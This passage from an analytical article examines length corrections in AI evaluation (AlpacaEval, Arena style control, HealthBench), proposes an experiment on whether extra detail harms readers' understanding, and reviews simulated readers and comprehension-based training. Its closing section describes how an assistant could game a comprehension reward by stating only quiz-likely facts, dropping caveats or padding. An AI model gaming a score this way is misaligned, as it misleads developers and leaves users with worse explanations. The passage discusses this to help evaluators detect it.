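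Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, the AI judge probably favored length more than people do. Arena's voters also favor longer answers, however, so close agreement with them does not show that a score is free of length bias.

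The correction works poorly when a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, because the regression has no data on short answers and its estimate of how the model would do at equal length is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem for one of its own models, whose answers had grown by an average of 1,883 characters. It suggests asking such models for shorter or longer answers to provide the missing data.

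Very short answers could also inflate the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, which is still far too high for such answers.

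### Style control on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, to users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control, which adds each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula. The ranking then depends on the part of each model's success that these features do not explain.

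For length, the calculation starts from the relative difference between two answers:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As a share of their combined length, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, whereas answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After putting all the features on a common scale, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If that scale is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

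When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. Any other feature that the formula leaves out, such as how entertaining an answer is, could distort the results in the same way.

With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes do not prove that the models that fell had padded their answers. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. If people vote for a long answer because it explains the reasoning, the formula may count part of that benefit as style. LMSYS planned randomized trials to address this.

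Arena has since introduced a version of the method that also accounts for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added corrections in May 2026 for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Other sites use similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also accounts for how long each answer takes to load.

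In August 2025, however, Arena made the uncorrected formula the default for its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently. A correction that suits casual conversation might therefore be wrong for explanations, where people may have better reasons to want a longer answer.

Since June 2026, Arena has also had a leaderboard for longer tasks that uses signs of success such as whether people download the resulting file or have to try again. These signs may be better than votes for judging whether people got what they needed. But people who have misunderstood an explanation may not know it, so they would have no reason to complain or try again.

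### The HealthBench adjustment

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses a checklist instead of votes. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, such as mentioning a warning sign, and assigned each criterion positive or negative points. An AI grader checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points the answer earns divided by the most it could earn.

Longer answers have more chances to meet the positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the score for length:

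adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000 characters)

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. The constant c depends on the version of the test. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations between physicians and a chat assistant. The table shows the penalties on a scale of 0 to 100.

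| Version | c | Penalty per 500 extra characters | Penalty for a 4,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.0000598 | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.0000040 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Suppose a 4,000-character answer has a raw score of 0.60 on HealthBench Professional. It is 2,000 characters over the 2,000-character threshold, so its adjusted score is 0.60 − 0.0000294 × 2,000 = 0.541, or 54.1 out of 100. On HealthBench Hard, the same raw score and length would give 44.3.

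Changing the figure of 2,000 characters to 3,000 would raise every model's score on a given test by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, so the figure is not a recommended length. Only c affects the ranking, because it sets how many points an extra character must add to be worth including.

The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) briefly explains how OpenAI chose c. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and calculated a linear length adjustment from the results, so c is presumably the average number of points these models gained per extra character. This method avoids the gap in AlpacaEval's data because the same models produced both shorter and longer answers.

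But a model set to be more verbose may add useful warnings as well as padding. If c includes the points gained from both, the adjustment removes the usual benefit of writing more, even when the extra text is useful. The constant also comes only from OpenAI's models, and another company's model might gain more or less from the same extra length.

### An adjusted ranking

In November 2026, the Korean company NAVER presented KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's Gemma 4 31B. Before adjustment for length, it had the highest HealthBench Hard score of the models its developers tested, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers also published adjusted scores for the version that answers without a reasoning phase. The approximate lengths in the table are calculated from the gap between the raw and adjusted scores.

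| Model | Hard: raw | Hard: adjusted | Hard: characters | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted | Professional: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 4,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 | 67.9 | 57.8 | 5,500 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 3,300 |

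On HealthBench Hard, adjusting for answer length moved KMed-31B from first place to third, 16 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench Professional, it put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had been leading.

NAVER's training also seems to have achieved less once scores are adjusted for length. KMed-31B scored 18.9 points higher than Gemma on HealthBench Hard before adjustment but only 6.8 points higher after it. The developers did not limit the length of answers during training, and they rewarded the model in part for meeting checklists much like HealthBench's. Training with checklists may therefore encourage long answers, much as training on human preferences can.

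KMed-31B's longer answers did meet more of the physicians' criteria, so the adjusted scores do not mean that nearly two thirds of the improvement was padding. They show only that OpenAI's constant would predict much of the gain from the extra length. A patient might be better off with the longer answer, or might miss the most important advice in it.

### The costs of a flat penalty

A flat penalty treats every additional character alike, so a model can make up for missing content by being brief. In OpenAI's own results, for example, GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw HealthBench score of 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant had 47.9. But GPT-5.3 Instant's answers were about 480 characters shorter, and both models had an adjusted score of 49.6. They were equally useful to a patient only if the burden of reading 480 more characters cancels out the benefit of the extra 2.9 points.

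Shorter answers can also account for part of an improvement in a length-adjusted score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score on HealthBench Hard was 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Its raw score rose by 5.8 points, and the other 2.7 came from its shorter answers. The model met more criteria with less text, which is an improvement under almost any view of length. But the adjusted score alone would not distinguish it from a model that had only shortened its answers.

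Taken literally, the formula would give an empty reply a 15.7-point bonus on HealthBench Hard, only about three points less than Gemma's adjusted score.

In practice, medical answers can become too short well before that. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system built from several AI agents. On HealthBench Professional, the system's answers of under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say the shortest answers scored badly because they left out facts on the checklist.

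Missing facts may not be the only reason. The researchers did not shorten answers and compare them with the originals, so the questions that received short answers could have been harder. Some short answers could also have been technical failures, since an earlier version of the system returned nothing for 20 of the 525 conversations.

The researchers then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting preambles and filler but never drug doses, time limits or warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The smaller length penalty alone should have added about 4.7 points. If both scores include the penalty, as the paper implies, the raw score fell by about 3.6 points. So the system may have cut some content that counted toward the score, even though it was told to cut only filler.

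The result also depended on the grader. In the paper's tables, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead of GPT-5.4, but a footnote gives these figures in the opposite order. With either grader, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Brevity can also reduce accuracy. In Phare, a 2025 benchmark, models made more factual errors when prompts told them to be brief. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the model answered fewer trivia questions correctly. An evaluation that rewards short answers should therefore check their accuracy separately, especially on subjects where a mistake could hurt someone.

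### Two answers of equal length

The argument about assistants concerns what the extra text does to a reader, so a useful test of these corrections is to hold length constant. Suppose two assistants give the same short answer about why ice floats, and each adds one sentence:

- Answer A adds "Density is the mass per unit volume."
- Answer B adds "An iceberg sank the *Titanic* in 1912."

Both sentences have seven words and 36 characters. For a reader who doesn't know what density is, the first is needed background and the second is a seductive detail. Answer A should be easier for this reader to understand.

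None of the corrections distinguishes between the two answers. In AlpacaEval, both differ in length from the baseline's answer by the same amount, so a given model would have the same length term for either. On Arena, the two answers are the same length and neither contains formatting. HealthBench Hard's formula would subtract about 0.29 points for each added sentence, including the space before it. YapBench, which measures only length, would also give both answers the same score.

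Any difference between the adjusted scores of answers A and B must therefore come from the raw scores. A checklist could favor answer A by including a point for explaining density, but answer B would then score lower only because it leaves out the definition. It would score the same as an answer with an equally long but dull irrelevant sentence, unless the checklist also deducted points for distracting material. HealthBench's format allows negative points, but someone would have to know in advance which details distract readers.

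Votes could be even less helpful, because some users might enjoy answer B more. Automatic metrics may not solve the problem either, since few of those that Guo and colleagues tested reliably predicted comprehension.

A length correction can still discourage seductive details. When answers are scored on a checklist, the sentence about the *Titanic* gets a length penalty and earns no points, so a developer has a reason to remove it. The sentence on density gets the same penalty but may earn enough points to offset it. With a good checklist, the correction could lead to better explanations even if the score doesn't measure harm.

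The penalty, however, does not depend on how much the extra detail harms understanding. Johnston's first experiment suggested that seductive details may lower recall more than dull details of the same length. If so, a length correction would penalize both equally. It would also penalize a sentence about the *Titanic* equally whether it came in the middle of the explanation or at the end, where a reader who already understands why ice floats could ignore it.

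## Testing whether extra detail harms users

The experiment below is a proposal for testing the argument's third premise directly. It combines methods that researchers already use.

### Four versions of one answer

All four versions contain the 35-word answer about why ice floats. Three of them add a sentence after the point about the lattice.

| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Core only | None |
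| Core plus background | "Density is the mass per unit volume." |
| Core plus seductive detail | "An iceberg sank the *Titanic* in 1912." |
| Core plus neutral text | "Shops often sell ice in sealed bags." |

All three added sentences are seven words long. Each comparison isolates something different:

- Core only against neutral text shows the effect of extra length.
- Neutral text against seductive detail shows the effect of interest, with length held constant.
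- Core only against seductive detail shows both effects together.
- Core only against background shows whether needed material helps enough to justify its length.

The comparison with background also shows whether the questions can detect changes in understanding. If readers who don't know what density is score no better when given the definition, the questions are probably too insensitive to detect harm either.

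Seven words may be too few to have a measurable effect. A real study would need longer explanations with several added sentences, on perhaps 20 or more topics, so that the result did not depend on the *Titanic*. The researchers should take the seductive details from replies that assistants have written, such as the remark about Jupiter's Great Red Spot. Otherwise they might find harm from a kind of detail that assistants rarely produce. A separate group would rate the sentences for interest beforehand, and the researchers would match the sentences' reading level, as in the better experiments on lessons.

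### What to measure

Each reader would go through six steps:

1. They answer general questions about water and density, which show how much they already know.
2. A computer assigns them one version at random. They read it at their own pace while the computer records the time.
3. They rate how well they understand why ice floats and predict their test score.
4. They answer comprehension and transfer questions. For some of these, the explanation stays on the screen, since users can normally look back.
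5. A week later, they answer new questions on the same content.
6. They see two versions of an answer to a different question and choose the one they would rather have received.

Readers choose between the two versions last because seeing the second version earlier could change their test scores. By then, though, they know the study is about understanding, which might influence their choice. A separate group should therefore compare answers without taking any test, as raters do for preference training.

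In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) used much of this procedure. They randomly assigned 124 people to one of three tools for learning about meiosis, a type of cell division, and tested them before and after. The first test covered cell division more broadly. By contrast, in *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) asked people the same six questions before and after they read about a scientific discovery. Readers who see the questions first know what to look for, which could change how much an irrelevant detail distracts them.

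Soós and colleagues calculated improvement in two ways. The raw gain is the final score minus the initial one, and the normalized gain divides this by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (final score − initial score) / (1 − initial score)

Someone who goes from 40% to 70% has a raw gain of 30 percentage points and a normalized gain of 0.5. The choice of measure can affect whether a difference is statistically significant. When Soós and colleagues compared two sets of AI-written articles, the difference was significant for normalized gain (p = 0.048) but not for raw gain (p = 0.695). Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they collect data. If participants are randomly assigned, the simplest choice is the final score, adjusted for prior knowledge.

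Researchers should not adjust comprehension scores for reading time. If padding makes people skim and therefore understand less, the adjustment would hide part of the harm. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) leaves reading time out of its main analysis for this reason, and *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes a similar argument about the length of explanations. Reading time is better treated as a separate outcome. Psychologists have long used it as an indirect measure of mental effort, as *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) notes, and a padded answer that takes longer to read wastes people's time even if they understand it equally well.

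### When readers prefer the answer that teaches them less

The most important result to look for is a reversal, in which most people choose the version with seductive detail over the core alone, but those who read it score lower on average. Both differences would have to be too large to attribute to chance.

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate such a result. Test scores are out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2.

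| Version | Comprehension | Transfer | Transfer after a week | Reading time | Perceived understanding (1–7) | Chosen over core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 45 s | 5.2 | – |
| Core plus background | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 56 s | 5.5 | 62% |
| Core plus seductive detail | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 57 s | 5.5 | 58% |
| Core plus neutral text | 7.4 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 56 s | 5.1 | 41% |

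In this example, preference training would reward both the background and the seductive detail, although only the background helps. The seductive detail lowers transfer by 0.4 points, 0.1 because it makes the explanation longer and 0.3 because it is interesting. Readers also feel that they have understood more, so their ratings would not show the loss.

Other results would count against the argument. If readers learned less from the seductive version but also disliked it, preference training would already discourage such details. If they liked it and learned just as much, assistants could keep the details with little harm to understanding.

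There are hints in existing studies that people may prefer a tool that teaches them less. Taneja and colleagues found that people rated a text-only chatbot as more engaging and easier to use than a search tool for the same textbook, but chatbot users averaged 6.55 out of 10 on the final test, compared with 6.77 for search tool users. That gap was not significant, and seven of the ten questions involved visuals, which put the text-only chatbot at a disadvantage. People who used a version of the chatbot that also showed pictures from the textbook averaged 7.24, significantly higher than those who used the text-only one, but the two versions were rated about equally, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in learning.

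*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin et al., 2026) found a negative correlation (−0.27) between how highly 123 people rated their sessions with a math tutor and how much they learned. Prior knowledge could explain this, because people who knew more at the start tended to give higher ratings and had less left to learn. The correlation was still negative within both the novice and intermediate groups, but it was significant only in the intermediate group.

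### How many readers the experiment needs

To compare two equal groups, researchers need approximately this many readers in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. The numerator is about 15.7.

The formula gives 613 readers per group for an effect of 0.16, the newest meta-analytic average for seductive details. A small correction raises this to about 615 per group, or 2,460 for all four versions. An effect of 0.33 would require about 145 per group, or 580 in total.

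Halving an effect quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it. If half of an effect of 0.16 came from length and half from interest, comparing neutral text with seductive detail would require about 2,450 readers per group. The delayed test also requires recruiting more readers, because some may not return. If one in five did not, the researchers would have to start with about 770 per group to finish with 615.

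Researchers would need fewer readers if they showed each person different versions on different topics, as Soós and colleagues did when they compared news articles, abstracts and social media posts. If people's scores on two versions had a correlation of 0.5, about 310 readers in total would be enough to detect an effect of 0.16, instead of 1,230. However, people who see one irrelevant fact after another may learn to ignore them.

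Small user studies can't settle whether extra detail harms users. With 20 readers per group, as in Tislar and Steelman's experiment, a study has about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. A difference would have to reach 0.64 to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true effect at least fourfold, and almost one in ten significant results would point in the wrong direction. A null result would be no more informative, because its confidence interval would extend about 0.6 either side of the estimate.

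Even Taneja and colleagues, with about 41 people per group, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.62 standard deviations. Confirming the gap they observed between the text-only chatbot and the search tool would take about 340 people per group. Smaller studies are still useful for finding confusing test questions and for asking readers why they misunderstood something.

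### Simulated readers

AI models can't replace people in this experiment, although they would make it much cheaper, because their reading comprehension is too good. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken and told the models to answer like a fifth grader. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly.

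Limiting the models' memory brought their average scores closer to the pupils'. In one version, a model first picked out at most four facts from the text and then answered from those facts alone. For the model that came closest to the pupils, this cut the gap in average scores from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the questions it got wrong were often not the ones that pupils found hard. The correlation between question difficulty for the model and for the pupils was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the pupils.

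This method also seems badly suited to testing seductive details, because the model selects facts by relevance. It would probably keep the lattice and drop the *Titanic*, whereas a distracted reader might do the opposite. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that real children may remember irrelevant details or miss the gist.

KnowSim, a simulator by Lee and colleagues, represents a topic as a network of concepts and tracks how well a simulated user understands each one. Each concept in a reply adds 1.75 to the user's load if it is new to them and 0.35 if they know it well. If the load exceeds the user's capacity, they learn less. For example, an answer about ice with five concepts, all new to the user, would create a load of 8.75. A user with a capacity of 3 would then learn at about 21% of the normal rate.

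This could show that an answer contains too many new ideas, but the network includes only concepts from a reference answer. Unless the reference answer mentions the *Titanic*, the sentence about it adds nothing to the load, so KnowSim would predict that the sentence does no harm.

Lee and colleagues compared the simulator KnowSim with 705 sessions between people and assistants. When people's results clearly differed between two assistants or teaching strategies, KnowSim correctly predicted which had the higher results 73% to 74% of the time. Most of those results were ratings, not test scores.

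A simulator can also nearly match people's average score without predicting which text teaches them more. When Soós and colleagues had a model answer their questions directly, it got 91.6% right, compared with 35.2% for people. It never chose "I do not know", while people chose it 24% of the time. The researchers then limited the model's memory, let it answer "I do not know", and sampled each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options. With these changes and some calibration, its score fell to 39.1%, but the correlation between simulated and human gains was only about 0.26.

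An irrelevant detail may lead readers to a specific misunderstanding that simulated readers may not reproduce. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones in online math tutoring. When the real student made a mistake, a model told to behave like a student made the same mistake 2% of the time. Training on real students' messages raised this to 8% at best. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that, for language learners, prompts that weakened a model lowered its scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' errors. A likely reason, which *StudentSim* (2026) discusses as the "competence paradox", is that a capable model's reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to know less.

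A simulator for the four-version experiment would need to predict how the added detail affects users' understanding. Researchers could run the experiment with people on 40 topics, tune the simulator on 20 of them, and check whether it predicts which details harm understanding on the other 20. Comparing the results from two halves of the human sample would show how accurate such predictions could be at best. Until a simulator passes this test, it is mainly useful for choosing which answers to test on people.

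### Question-answering checks and live products

Automatic question answering, as in QAEval, can check that all four versions keep the core content intact, but not whether people understand it. No automatic measure seems to do that well. Soós and colleagues compared people's learning with several measures of textual similarity and with an AI judge's ratings of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. The correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.30, and none was clearly different from zero.

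A company could instead run the experiment in its own product. It could easily reach thousands of users, who would have real reasons to read the answers. But the signals a product normally collects are ambiguous. For example, a user may ask a follow-up question because the answer was confusing or because it made them curious. So the company would need to ask comprehension questions, which most users would probably skip.

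The users who answered the test might differ from those who didn't, which could bias the comparison even with random assignment. Suppose padded answers drive away impatient readers, who also tend to understand less. The remaining readers in that group would then be better readers on average, and the padding would look less harmful than it was.

Live tests also raise a consent problem. Users who ask about a medicine have not agreed to receive an answer that the company suspects is harder to understand. The company could ask for volunteers before assigning versions and test only low-stakes topics, though volunteers may read more carefully than other users. It should also report how many people in each group skipped the test. No company appears to have published a live test of this kind.

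### The NoteAid chatbot

If researchers can measure users' comprehension, developers could train assistants to improve it. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) tried this with NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains the notes that patients receive when they leave the hospital.

The researchers trained a small Llama model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate conversations that GPT-4o-mini had written about invented patients. In the second, it talked to GPT-4o-mini, which played the patient and then took a multiple-choice quiz on the note. The Llama model's reward was the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. No real patients took part in the training, so the reward depended on a model's comprehension.

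The chatbot's replies became shorter during the second stage, although the reward included no penalty for length. Jang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary information lowered the simulated patient's score. They did not test this explanation, but the result is encouraging because it shows that training on a quiz doesn't have to produce longer answers.

In the test with people, 13 students played patients and spent 15 minutes learning about a note they could not see. They then took a comprehension test.

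| Who explained the note | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person without medical expertise | 5 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 0.719 |
| Medical expert | 4 | 0.750 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot outperforms non-experts, but their groups were too small for a statistical test. The gap between the chatbot and the non-experts is less than one question per student on a test of 5 to 10 questions. The students also did not try the chatbot as it was before the second stage of training, so even a large advantage over non-experts would not show that rewarding comprehension had helped.

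Soós and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They trained a model on AI-written science articles, using only those for which their simulated reader predicted a positive gain, and then tested the trained model's articles on people. Readers answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for articles from an AI agent built on the same base model. They also preferred the new articles in 87% of comparisons, so the articles that people preferred overall were also the ones that taught them more. However, the study did not test people on articles from a model trained without the filter, so ordinary training on good examples could explain the improvement.

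### Gaming a comprehension score

An assistant trained to raise a comprehension score can game it by stating the facts likely to be on the quiz and leaving out the rest. Soós and colleagues warn that their method could favor articles that make questions easy to answer at the expense of nuance, uncertainty and scientific caution. If the quiz on ice has no questions about exceptions, a model can say that all solids sink or float for the same simple reason without lowering its score. Jang and colleagues report that their chatbot's conversational skills declined somewhat during the second stage, when the reward depended only on the quiz.

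A quiz could also encourage padding. Repeating each tested fact three times might raise the score, particularly if the simulated reader does not lose attention. Adjusting the score for length would discourage this, but it could also penalize a useful warning that the quiz did not cover.

A chatbot can also score well with simulated readers without explaining things well to people. GPT-4o-mini wrote NoteAid's training notes and quizzes and played the patient, so the chatbot may have learned to explain things in a way that suits GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient could also have answered some questions from its own medical knowledge, which would reward the chatbot for things it had not explained. Scarlatos and colleagues, who trained simulated students on scores from other models, caution that such training can exploit errors in the scoring, and they recommend checking the results with human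 experts.

A possible improvement is to base the reward on predictions of what people do. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate model estimates the probability that a person will make the right decision after reading an explanation. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it is −0.11 at 90% and −2.30 at 10%. This heavily penalizes explanations that are likely to mislead people. But the predictions could become unreliable if training produced explanations unlike those the separate model learned from.

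Developers should therefore keep some questions and readers out of training. Someone who has not seen the assistant's answers could write new transfer questions for each round of testing, and experts could check the assistant's answers for missing caveats. If quiz scores rose during training but new readers did no better on the new questions, the developers would know that they had improved the scores without improving the explanations.
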